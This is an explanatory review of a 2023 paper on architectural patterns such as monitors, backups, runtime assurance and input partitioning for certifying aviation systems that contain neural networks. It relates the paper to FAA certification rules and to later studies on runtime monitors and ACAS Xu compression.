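# "Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems" by Fenn, Nicholson, Pai and Wilkinson: its claims and reception

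## The paper's question and the aviation rules behind it

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* is about how to design an aircraft system that can be safe even though one of its parts is a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Jane Fenn and Michael Wilkinson of the defence company BAE Systems wrote it with Mark Nicholson of the University of York and Ganesh Pai, who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 9 January 2023 and presented it in York on 7 February at the thirty-first symposium of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, which printed it in the proceedings.

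A neural network might find the runway in a camera image or spot other aircraft, jobs that are hard to program by hand. But nobody can yet provide the assurance for it that aviation regulators expect of flight software. Designers have had the same problem with commercial off-the-shelf software, and have contained the untrusted software by how they arranged the rest of the system around it. Fenn and colleagues ask how far that approach can be taken, and how a designer can combine trusted and untrusted parts into a system that counts as safe.

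Fenn, Nicholson, Pai and Wilkinson propose architectural patterns, which are reusable arrangements of parts such as a main function with a monitor and a backup, and test them by analysis. They use the term "complex function" for the part whose behaviour is hard to assure. For each pattern, they work out what engineers would have to show about every part and whether anyone knows how to show it. They ran no experiment and offer no finished safety case, so their verdicts depend on the quality of their reasoning and of the certification rules it starts from.

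Two of the four authors sat on a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (groups G-34 and WG-114), which was still drafting a process standard for aviation products containing AI. Fenn and colleagues explained in their symposium slides that they were responsible for the committee's guidance on system architectures, and that a standard is the wrong place for teaching material. They had found little written on the subject at the level of whole systems, because experienced engineers mostly carry that knowledge in their heads. Many newcomers from AI have little experience of safety engineering or certification. Fenn and colleagues wrote the paper as a first attempt at an entry-level guide for these newcomers, and do not present it as a complete survey of patterns.

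The paper's scope is narrower than its title implies. Although two of its authors work for a defence company, the paper uses the terms and rules of civil aviation throughout, and it considers only one kind of AI, the neural network.

### Failure rates and development assurance levels

Aircraft systems go wrong because parts break or because designers make mistakes. Civil aviation has a separate control for each cause, and neither suits neural networks well.

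Regulators, chiefly the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), set numerical targets for breakage so that the worst failures are the rarest. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for large aeroplanes, gives the severity classes and probabilities below. The last column adds the development assurance level (DAL) that the industry normally assigns to each class before a designer claims any credit for architecture.

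| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
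| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

Engineers arrive at a figure like one in a billion by combining known failure rates for components, rather than by waiting for accidents. In one of the FAA's examples, a failure that occurs once in a million flight hours is catastrophic only if a second, hidden fault is already present. If the hidden fault is present one thousandth of the time, the combination occurs once in a billion flight hours.

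This arithmetic is hard to apply to design mistakes. A programming error produces the same wrong output every time the software receives the triggering input, in every aircraft that carries it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the older edition that Fenn and colleagues cite, excluded software from its methods because it is "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after development. Exhaustive testing is not feasible either, because a complex system has too many states to test.

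Aviation rules therefore control how people build the system. The DAL sets how strictly they must write and check requirements, review and test the design, and keep evidence of this work. Level A is the strictest and level E the least strict. The DAL grades effort, which gives regulators confidence that few serious errors remain, but it is not a measured failure rate. It also differs from the safety integrity levels common in other industries, which Fenn and colleagues associate with reliability targets, so a conclusion that depends on a DAL does not apply unchanged to a car.

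Both controls apply to the two kinds of failure in the FAA's 1988 definition, "a loss of function, or a malfunction". Fenn and colleagues distinguish loss of function, when the system delivers no output, from erroneous function, when the output is wrong or badly timed. Pilots notice at once when an airspeed display goes blank, and they turn to the standby instrument. If the display instead shows a false but believable speed, they may trust it and slow the aircraft into a stall. Loss of function is usually easier to detect, and Fenn and colleagues expect this to hold for neural networks too, so most of their analysis is about erroneous function.

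### Fail-safe design and the SHARD guidewords

The numbers rest on an older idea, the fail-safe design concept. The designer must assume that any single element will fail during any flight, however unlikely, and ensure that the failure is not catastrophic. The designer must also consider further failures on the same flight, including hidden ones.

The FAA lists eleven principles for achieving this. Some concern how parts are arranged: redundancy or backups, isolation so that one failure does not cause another, indication of failures to the crew, and a designed failure path that directs a failure's effects to where they do less harm. Others concern the parts themselves, including their quality (with limits on service life), proven reliability, checkability, limits on the damage a failure can do, and tolerance of foreseeable human errors from design through maintenance. The other two are crew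 procedures and margin, tenth on the list, which allows for adverse conditions that nobody can define or foresee. The FAA adds that one principle is rarely enough and that a safe design usually needs two or more.

Some of these are hard to claim for a neural network, especially proven reliability. Redundancy also helps less than it seems to, because two copies of one network will make the same mistake on the same image. A second copy protects against a broken processor but not against bad training. This is why Fenn and colleagues emphasize diversity and independence in choosing among architectures.

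To find out what could go wrong in a design, they point to SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a method from Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, a doctoral thesis at York. SHARD adapts a technique from the process industries. The analyst takes each flow of information in the design and uses a guideword to suggest a way in which it could depart from the intention. The next step is to look for plausible causes, harmful effects and any protection already in place, and to recommend a change where the protection falls short. The paper uses five guidewords:

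- Omission: an output that should come does not. Another aircraft is in plain view of a camera-based traffic detector, and no alert sounds.
- Commission: an output comes when nothing called for it. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, show a network that took a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped mount.
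- Early: an automatic landing system raises the nose for touchdown while the aircraft is still well above the runway.
- Late: a collision warning reaches the pilot after the last moment at which a turn would have helped.
- Value: the output comes on time with the wrong content. A landing system places the start of the runway a hundred metres from where it is.

Omission is loss of function, and the other four are forms of erroneous function.

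The authors have ties to SHARD's origins. British Aerospace, a predecessor of BAE Systems, supplied case studies for the thesis, and Nicholson co-wrote a 1995 paper on related work. In one company trial, the analysis exposed a problem that the project team had found only when it tested the system on a rig. The analysis cost less than a twenty-fifth of the redevelopment that followed, although Pumfrey warns that this one find distorts the figure. Pumfrey also acknowledges that the guidewords will almost certainly miss some deviations that can happen, and that the analysis produces requirements but no evidence that the finished system meets them. Fenn and colleagues likewise say what engineers would have to prove, but do not prove it themselves. They also leave open whether neural networks need additional guidewords.

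### The single channel design

The simplest pattern puts the complex function on a single path from input to output, with no monitor or backup. The neural network must then meet all the safety requirements. If a wrong output could destroy the aircraft, engineers would have to show that the network alone meets the one-in-a-billion target and the objectives of DAL A. The purest example would be an "end-to-end" network that moves the elevators, rudder and ailerons directly from a camera image. Cima and colleagues advise against such designs. They use the learned part only to process single images and use conventional software to track objects over time.

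Fenn and colleagues accept the single channel only where the safety requirements are minimal. They name two obstacles to using it where the requirements are higher. There was no accepted way to predict how often a neural network will fail per operating hour, and there was no approach that aviation regulators accepted for showing high assurance in machine learning.

Testing alone cannot overcome the first obstacle. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. For conventional equipment, engineers can instead calculate the failure rate from the known rates of its components, but they can't do this for a neural network because its weights have no such rates.

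A footnote in the paper mentions a contrary claim by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of autonomous flight software. They had said that they could determine failure rates for neural networks, but they withheld the method. Their joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and produced a 135-page report, of which a 104-page extract is public. EASA said the work relied on certain assumptions and one specific use case, visual guidance for landing, and planned to generalise it later.

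The public extract of the follow-up report by Cima and colleagues at least gives the form of the guarantee:

E[m(f(x), f̂(x))] < E_in + ε

Here x is an input the network receives in service, f(x) is the true answer (where the runway is, say), f̂(x) is the network's answer, and m measures the error between the two. The left side is the average error in service. E_in is the error that developers observed in development, and ε, which shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, is an allowance for inputs the network has not seen. So the network should do as well in the air as it did in development, to within a margin that developers can calculate.

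This is a real result, but it is not yet a failure rate per flight hour. It holds only if the images met in flight come from the same distribution as the development data, and Cima and colleagues list a badly specified operating space among the most common pitfalls in practice. An average can also hide parts of that space where the network performs poorly. The units differ too, because the result applies to each image and the target to each flight hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if every wrong answer were catastrophic, the one-in-a-billion target would allow about three errors in a hundred trillion images. The actual requirement for each image is less strict because tracking software can tolerate isolated errors. It handles runs of errors less well, and Cima and colleagues expect these wherever training data were thin. On the public evidence, Fenn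 and colleagues were right not to rely on the claim.

EASA's answer to the second obstacle is learning assurance, a development process with added steps for managing data, training the model and verifying what it has learned. When Fenn and colleagues wrote, EASA's guidance did not yet cover high-criticality uses. That gap has since narrowed but not closed. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA now sets objectives for developers, but there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) adds that developers often fall back on testing the network with data held out from training, which cannot suffice for an assurance case. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Pai derives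 the performance a model must reach from the safety required of the system.

Even with an agreed failure rate, a single channel could not be used for the most critical functions. With a few narrow exceptions, the FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. A neural network used for these functions therefore needs other components around it, and much of the proof of safety must then depend on those components.

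## Monitors, backups and runtime assurance

A designer can pair a neural network with a part that checks it, a part that can take over from it, or both. ARP 4754, the industry's 1996 guidance on developing aircraft systems, lists an active-monitor design and a backup design. Fenn and colleagues work out how each design changes when the complex function is learned.

### Active monitors and backups

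In the active-monitor design, a monitor runs alongside the complex function. When the monitor detects a problem, it disconnects the function's output or marks that output as invalid so that other equipment ignores it. This guards against erroneous function but not loss of function, because the aircraft has no output once the monitor has acted.

The design saves effort because the monitor is usually much simpler than the function it checks. Engineers can develop the monitor to DAL A and the complex function only to DAL C. But to write a reliable check, they must know how outputs should follow from inputs. For conventional software, checking that the inputs lie within a permitted range may be enough. A neural network can receive an image with every pixel in range and still put the runway in the wrong place. It may also perform badly in some parts of its operational domain, which the monitor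 must then recognise. The more irregular those parts are, the more complicated the monitor becomes and the harder it is to verify to DAL A.

The backup design guards against loss of function. It has no separate monitor, so the complex function must detect its own failure, suspend itself and alert the backup. For conventional systems, the guidance allows a DAL A primary with a DAL C backup if the two are sufficiently independent. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing these levels when the primary is a neural network, so that the backup has the higher level.

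The reversal means the less trusted part must detect its own faults. A network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway produces output that looks normal, and Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that perception software can detect such errors in its own output. The designer must also decide how good the backup should be. A "limp home" function with reduced performance may be acceptable if it runs once in a thousand flights, but not if it runs on every third flight.

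Industry soon found these designs impractical on their own and began to combine them. In the combined design, a monitor switches from the complex function to a conventionally assured backup.

| Design | Main protection | DALs with a conventional complex function | DALs with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active monitor | Erroneous function | Monitor A, complex function C | Same split, with a harder monitor to build |
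| Backup | Loss of function | Primary A, backup C | Primary C, backup A |
| Combined | Both | Monitor A, backup A, complex function C | Same split, but only under conditions that may be out of reach |

When a monitor switches from a neural network to its backup, an abrupt change in output could itself be dangerous. Designers usually choose a network because it does something better than conventional software, so the backup will only approximate its output, in value or in timing. Engineers may therefore have to treat the switching behaviour as a safety requirement. But they learn where to switch from tests made while developing the network, and those tests may be less rigorous than a DAL A monitor needs. If so, the usual assumption that the monitor costs much less than the complex function may be wrong.

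### What the monitor should watch

Fenn and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained on images taken in good visibility that then has to work in low light. A designer could have the monitor check any of three things.

A monitor that checks the network's inputs receives the same dark image as the network. It can reject the image before the network's answer does any harm, but engineers must know how dark an image can be before the answer becomes unreliable. Finding that limit requires an understanding of how the network turns inputs into outputs, which engineers lack.

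A monitor on the outputs avoids that requirement, since it only checks the answer against fixed criteria. But it is difficult to define a safe answer without reference to the image. A plausibility check would accept a runway position that is plausible but wrong. Timing can also cause problems, because the network may run on specialised hardware and deliver its answer earlier than the monitor is designed to receive it.

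The remaining option is for the monitor to use a sensor independent of the camera and the network, such as a light or visibility meter, to check whether conditions are within the operational domain. This protects only against conditions that engineers already know to be harmful, and they must establish those conditions with the rigour the monitor's DAL requires.

Fenn and colleagues report an objection to this last option from Jha, Rushby and Shankar's *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (2020), that the main system's perception will always be better than the monitor's. Jha and colleagues' own argument is narrower. It concerns monitors that judge a whole plan several steps ahead and so need a picture of the world nearly as good as the main system's. If conventional software builds that picture, it will be less accurate and raise false alarms. If the software were accurate enough,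 the main system could use it too and would not need the network. If the monitor uses machine learning instead, the original assurance problem returns, and a duplicate system will probably receive less development and testing than the main one. Jha and colleagues endorse independent monitors for checks on the operational domain and for last-second protection. The light meter in the example is a monitor of that kind, so the objection does not apply to it.

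Jha and colleagues' own proposal, model-centred assurance, keeps a model of the surroundings and uses it to predict each sensor's next reading. If the reading differs slightly from the prediction, the system makes a small update to the model. It treats a large difference as a "surprise" that may mean a faulty sensor, a misread image or a real change in the world, and further software works out which. The main hazard is a consistent blind spot. A system that never detects red cars will predict a road without them, and what it detects will match the prediction. Jha and colleagues proposed searching for such blind spots in simulation, but they presented no case study. Fenn and colleagues left the proposal's suitability for aviation to future work, because it did not fit the patterns they were considering.

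### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance (RTA) is the general form of the combined design, with monitors on both inputs and outputs. It works as follows:

1. An input-assurance function checks the raw sensor data and passes trusted data to the monitors.
2. The complex function computes its output as usual.
3. The monitors look for invalid inputs, deviant outputs or abnormal execution of the program.
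4. If they find a condition that could violate safety, a switch hands over to an assured alternative function, which keeps the aircraft safe even if it cannot complete the mission.

The monitors, switch and alternative functions form a "wrapper" around the complex function. ASTM International, a standards body, publishes a recommended practice, F3269-21, for such designs. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) consider runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems, until engineers can prove properties of neural network controllers. Fenn and colleagues are more cautious and raise four concerns.

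**The boundary of the complex function.** A neural network usually comes with conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Some of this software does the same work as a monitor, such as checking ranges or handling missing values, so a designer may be tempted to put the monitor in the same unit. Then either the monitor would have only the network's level of assurance, which defeats its purpose, or the whole unit would have to meet the monitor's level, which is expensive. Drawing the boundary tightly around the network also has a drawback, because the surrounding software then needs the monitor's level of assurance. A compromise is to move only the safety-relevant input checks into a separate assured function and leave routine steps, such as rescaling data, with the network.

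Many monitors for out-of-distribution inputs are themselves machine-learned, so they raise the same doubts as the network they monitor. A monitor for the operational domain needs a complete description of that domain, which is difficult to write for a camera looking at the outside world. The hardest errors to catch occur on inputs that resemble the training data but that the network still gets wrong. Nobody can write a specification for detecting these inputs because they aren't known beforehand.

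**The allocation of assurance.** Suppose the wrapper must meet DAL A. Current processes then impose three conditions:

1. Engineers must assure the network to at least DAL C.
2. The monitors must correctly detect every failure condition of the network, under all operating conditions.
3. No failure condition of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

Designers can take this credit only once. If an arrangement higher up, such as at the level of the whole system, has already lowered the required level of assurance, adding a wrapper cannot lower it again. Fenn and colleagues think the third condition can be met in principle, by isolating the monitor from the network, but they doubt that anyone can meet the other two. Under these rules the network still needs a moderate level of assurance of its own, DAL C, and there was no agreed way to demonstrate it when they wrote. This problem is easy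 to overlook because people often describe runtime assurance as a way to use a component that nobody can certify.

A real system may have several monitors and several alternatives, arranged in layers. When the monitors disagree, choosing among the alternatives is a decision under uncertainty, and the switching logic may become as hard to assure as the network. Fenn and colleagues are more optimistic when engineers can specify the logic precisely, because the engineers may then be able to prove mathematically that even a learned implementation follows the specification. Splitting one large network into several simple ones might make each easier to monitor, but the designer would then have to keep the monitors consistent and synchronised. Fenn and colleagues leave open whether splitting the network would make things simpler overall.

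### The Auto GCAS precedent

Fenn and colleagues find the evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation compelling, and cite the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for fighter aircraft. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, it combines navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to predict a collision with the ground. At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, though the pilot can override it. In one case it recovered an F-16 whose student pilot had lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre. The system entered service in late 2014, and Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s.

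Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Its monitor is conventional software, and the complex function it monitors is the human pilot. It shows that a monitor can safely take control from something unpredictable, but it had three advantages that may be missing with a camera-based network. Engineers could define the danger from position, speed and terrain, without interpreting an image. A safe response was nearly always available, because the aircraft could climb. The monitor also did not have to prevent every collision. Hobbs and Li give its priorities in order as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", so its designers accepted that it would miss some collisions to avoid disturbing a pilot who was already qualified to fly without it. By contrast, a DAL A wrapper around a DAL C network must detect every failure to meet the second condition.

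### How many errors may a monitor miss?

A short calculation, which is an illustration and does not appear in Fenn and colleagues' paper, gives a sense of how strict that condition is. It starts from the FAA target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Let r be the rate of dangerous network errors per flight hour and m the share that the monitor misses. If every missed error is catastrophic and the backup always works, the design needs

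r × m ≤ 10⁻⁹

If the network makes one dangerous error every 1,000 flight hours, the monitor may miss at most one error in a million. Engineers would need about three million examples of the network's errors to show this with 95% confidence by testing, and the monitor would have to catch every one. If the network makes one error every 100,000 hours, the monitor may miss one in 10,000, and engineers would need only about 30,000 examples. If only one missed error in a hundred led to a catastrophe, the monitor could miss a hundred times as many.

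The examples must also represent the errors that occur in flight. A monitor that does well on average can still fail on the images that confuse the network, and m depends only on those images. Even a good figure would not be enough, because the FAA generally regards numerical analysis alone as insufficient for catastrophic failures.

### A test on runway images

How close current monitors come is the subject of Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a small object detector to find runways in synthetic images of landing approaches and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 runways that it had not seen before. They placed three monitors in series:

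- An operational-domain monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude, as separate sensors would report them, to check that it was within a defined approach cone.
- An out-of-distribution monitor compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the training images.
- A "model-scope" monitor looked for unusual values inside the network, compared with those that accompanied correct detections in training.

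Without monitors, the detector made an error on 20.2% of the images. The table gives every figure as a share of all images.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught more than twice as many errors as any single monitor, but they still missed about half. They also rejected about 41% of all images, most of which the detector had handled correctly, so a backup would have been in use for much of the approach. Dario and colleagues conclude that this availability is too low for safety-critical systems.

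These percentages are not directly comparable with the one-in-a-million figure. They count single images, and a landing system can tolerate some isolated errors. The researchers also chose a simple out-of-distribution monitor to illustrate the principle, and applied a strict standard for how closely the detected runway had to match the true one. Even with generous allowances for these differences, a monitor that misses half the errors falls far short of detecting every failure condition.

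Another experiment used artificially degraded images, which come close to Fenn and colleagues' case of poor visibility. The operational-domain monitor did not help, because fog does not change the aircraft's position and the data included no weather sensor readings. In the heaviest fog, the detector was wrong on 29.3% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor reduced undetected errors to 1.2% of images, but it rejected about 95% of all images, including most of those the detector had read correctly. It did much worse with a moderate "frosted" blur, where the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images and the monitor missed errors on 32.7%. The blur evidently harmed the detector without much changing the four image properties that the monitor measured. An independent sensor would help with fog, if engineers had foreseen the need for one, but probably not with a blurred lens.

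### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

False alarms are also a problem in road vehicles, and *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce them. Simplex is researchers' name for pairing a high-performance controller with a simple, verifiable one. Perception Simplex, an earlier version of the system, checks a car's learned obstacle detector against a conventional one that uses lidar, a laser range sensor. Its designers can prove that the conventional detector finds any obstacle above a certain height at a given distance, so they can calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the conventional detector cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so the car brakes for harmless objects beside its path.

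Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the lane boundaries found by the learned system. Designers normally forbid this, because an error in the learned part could then corrupt the check on it. Bansal and colleagues represent the software as a graph in which arrows show how faults spread, and derive a rule for what the safety layer may use:

- It may use a learned function that is independent of the one it monitors, meaning that no path of arrows leads from either to the other. Lane detection qualifies.
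- It may not use a function upstream of the monitored one, because a single fault could then disable both the obstacle detector and the check on it.
- They also exclude functions downstream of the monitored one, which would create a loop that their proof does not cover.

This rule keeps the original guarantee that a fault in the obstacle detector cannot lead to an unsafe action, provided lane detection works. If both fail, the risk is at least as high as under Perception Simplex, but no higher than with no safety layer. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles are stationary and sensors work.

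In simulation, Bansal and colleagues made the learned system miss an obstacle, and ran each design ten times. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, while both Simplex designs stopped safely every time. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex finished the route in only one of ten runs and Synergistic Simplex in seven. In a separate test of communication in the other direction, when the safety layer rejected a plan, it sent the planner the obstacle's location so that the planner could look for another route before the safety layer braked. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

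The gain in availability is large, although it comes from a few runs on clear days without traffic. The result does less to answer Fenn and colleagues' doubts about assurance. Lane detection becomes part of the wrapper, so by their reasoning engineers would have to assure it to the wrapper's level, which is DAL A in the most critical cases. The independence in the proof is also weaker than aviation requires. Lane and obstacle detection can use the same camera and lidar data, so glare or heavy rain might make both fail at once even though neither feeds the other. The FAA treats failures with a common cause as a single failure, and a single failure must not be catastrophic. An aircraft designer using this approach would therefore need to show that the two learned functions do not fail together, as well as that neither feeds the other.

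## Three further designs: safe values, corrected outputs and divided inputs

Runtime assurance either accepts or rejects the network's answer. Fenn and colleagues also assess three other designs. Value overriding replaces an uncertain answer with a safe one, function modification corrects every answer, and input partitioning gives the network only the inputs it handles correctly. The first two come from research on road vehicles, and the third from work on aircraft collision avoidance.

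### Value overriding

This design suits a network that outputs an estimate of a single quantity and the uncertainty of that estimate. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a convoy in which the following vehicle must keep a gap long enough to stop safely if the leader brakes. The gap needed depends on the grip of the leader's tyres. More grip lets the leader stop sooner, so the dangerous error is to underestimate the grip.

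A conventional controller always assumes the highest friction coefficient that could occur, 1.1. This is safe, but it leaves a larger gap than necessary when the road has less grip. If grip alone limits braking, a leader travelling at 70 km/h stops in about 17.5 metres at a coefficient of 1.1, but needs about 24 metres on dry asphalt, where the coefficient is 0.8. A follower using the true value could drive about 6.5 metres closer.

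Groß and colleagues place a checker between the network and the calculation of the gap. It has two basic forms:

- An uncertainty supervisor receives one friction value and the probability that it is too low. If that probability exceeds a fixed limit, the supervisor substitutes the worst-case value.
- A safety margin selector receives the probability for every possible friction value. It picks a value whose chance of being too low is within the limit.

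Each form also has an adaptive version, which relaxes the limit when the situation is less risky. In the simulation, the limit was one in a million, or one in 100,000 while a human driver was supervising. The table shows the average gap the follower needed with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds.

| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Worst-case friction at all times | 14.67 m |
| One uncertainty figure, fixed at design time | 13.73 m |
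| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m |

The best method shortened the gap by 29%. With a human-like reaction time of 0.8 seconds the saving was 13%.

Fenn and colleagues derive four requirements that Groß and colleagues do not make explicit. Engineers must establish the worst-case value independently and validate the uncertainty distributions used to choose replacements. For a quantity like friction, they could do both by measurement, modelling or simulation. Showing that the network's uncertainty estimates are trustworthy is harder. A network can give a wrong value with low estimated uncertainty, especially when an input is unlike its training data or has been altered by an attacker, and the checker then passes the wrong value on. The simulation could not expose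 this problem because it calculated the uncertainty from the same distribution that it assumed for the friction, so the savings it showed are those of a network whose uncertainty estimates are always accurate.

The system must still identify its situation correctly, because the adaptive versions use this to set the limit. Existing sensors may be enough in particular cases. In general, though, identifying the situation is itself the perception problem, so the system would need assured perception to decide how far to trust its perception.

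Groß and colleagues accept smaller margins in low-risk situations because they believe that always assuming the worst case would make autonomous systems perform unacceptably badly. A collision at very low speed does less harm, so a designer might tolerate a higher chance of one. Groß and colleagues also note that the car industry's standard ISO 26262 forbids engineers from dividing situations so finely that the required integrity level drops inappropriately.

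Fenn and colleagues reply that this reasoning conflicts with the fail-safe principle on margins, because the adaptive versions use part of the margin to improve performance. Small reductions in margin can also accumulate across aircraft, airports and air traffic control until the whole operation is riskier than the one regulators approved, a process known as practical drift. They conclude that the design is unlikely to be acceptable in its current form, particularly at the higher DALs.

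That conclusion is sound for the adaptive versions, and the simulation suggests that giving them up would lose little of the saving, since the margin selector with a fixed limit kept 94% of the largest saving. But a fixed limit also reduces the margin below the worst case, and it covers only the errors that the uncertainty estimate accounts for. A designer could add a constant allowance for unforeseen errors, but this would reduce the saving. To convert the limit on each estimate into a rate per flight hour, an engineer would also have to know how the uncertainties at successive moments depend on each other, which Groß and colleagues leave open.

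### Function modification

An object detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object in an image. If the box is too small, the software that plans the vehicle's path may treat the uncovered part of the object as empty space. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, counted a pedestrian detection as safe only if the box contained the whole pedestrian. They added a step that enlarged the network's boxes by a factor measured from data, rather than retraining the network. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, replaced the measured factor with one they could prove sufficient.

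The proof uses intersection over union (IoU), the usual measure of how well a predicted box matches the true one:

IoU = area where the boxes overlap ÷ total area that they cover together

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not touch. The theorem concerns upright rectangles whose IoU is at least some value α above zero. The smallest enlargement about the centre that guarantees that the predicted box covers the true one is

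k = (2 − α)/α = 2/α − 1

Suppose an object is 4 metres wide and the predicted box has the right height but covers only the object's left half, so the IoU is 0.5. The box is 2 metres wide, so its left and right edges are 1 metre from its centre, but the object's right edge is 3 metres from that centre. The box must therefore grow by a factor of 3 to cover the object, which matches the formula. Schuster and colleagues prove that the worst possible arrangement is this one, with the whole shortfall at one end of one axis.

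Fenn and colleagues describe the factor as "proportional to the IoU", but this is a slip, because the factor falls as the IoU rises. Their analysis does not depend on the phrase. The table compares the proved factor with the factors that Schuster and colleagues measured for the width of cars in simulated road images.

| Minimum IoU | Proved factor | Largest measured | Average measured |
|---|---|---|---|
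| 0.1 | 19.00 | 4.40 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

The guarantee requires much larger boxes when the detector is imprecise. At an IoU of 0.5, the average box needed to grow by about 8%, but the proof requires tripling its width and height, which makes its area nine times as large. A safety buffer in the path planner can replace some of this enlargement, but only a little for large objects. With half a metre added on each side, the enlargement factor for the widest possible view of a car falls only from 3 to 2.87.

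Fenn and colleagues' main objection is that enlargement helps only when the network has found a real object. If the network misses an aircraft, there is no box to enlarge, and if it reports one that does not exist, there is no true box to cover, so the IoU is zero and the theorem does not apply. False detections can also be dangerous, since they may cause an unnecessary manoeuvre or add to the pilot's workload. Schuster and colleagues left both missed and "ghost" objects to later work. A designer would need an additional safeguard, such as a second channel with different sensors and a different detector, or a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs.

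Fenn and colleagues also require assurance that the network behaves as expected throughout its domain, because the theorem guarantees coverage only if every detection in service reaches the assumed IoU. Nobody can check this in flight, since calculating the IoU requires the true box. If a designer assumes 0.5 and a detection reaches only 0.4, the box may need to be enlarged by a factor of 4 but will be enlarged by only 3. Meeting the assumed IoU is easier than producing perfect boxes, but engineers still have to show that the network always does so.

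The method also suits only some tasks. An oversized box around an obstacle errs on the safe side, but a landing system needs the runway's precise location, so a larger box around the runway would not help.

### Input partitioning and ACAS Xu

ACAS X is a new family of systems that warn of mid-air collisions, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, ACAS Xu takes the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and chooses one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on scores that its designers calculated beforehand for every advisory at every point on a grid of possible encounters and stored in a lookup table, as Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) explain in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

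The table needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, but a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate an early version of the table in about a thousandth of the space.

These networks are not safe by themselves. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to find encounters that would lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flew straight, and they usually found a collision within a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. Another collision came after the advisory changed suddenly as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.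 Bak and Tran did not test the original table, so some of the collisions may come from the table rather than its compression.

The hybrid design in Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, keeps the networks but avoids using them where they disagree with the table:

1. Before flight, engineers divide the space of encounters into boxes whose corners are points on the table's grid. There were 304,000 boxes for encounters at fixed speeds with no vertical separation.
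2. Verification software tries to prove that every advisory the network could give anywhere in a box is one that the table allows there.
3. If the proof fails, the engineers store the table's entries for that box in a "safety net".
4. In flight, a check module finds the box that contains the current encounter. It uses the safety net if the box is stored there, and the network otherwise.

Fenn and colleagues generalise this to any design in which different channels handle different inputs and at least one channel contains no machine learning. For a highly critical function, they require strong assurance of four things:

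- The check module calls the backup only where the network and the backup are known to disagree.
- It routes all other inputs and outputs to and from the correct channel.
- The backup is correct against a validated specification of the whole function.
- The network is correct against the same specification wherever the system uses it.

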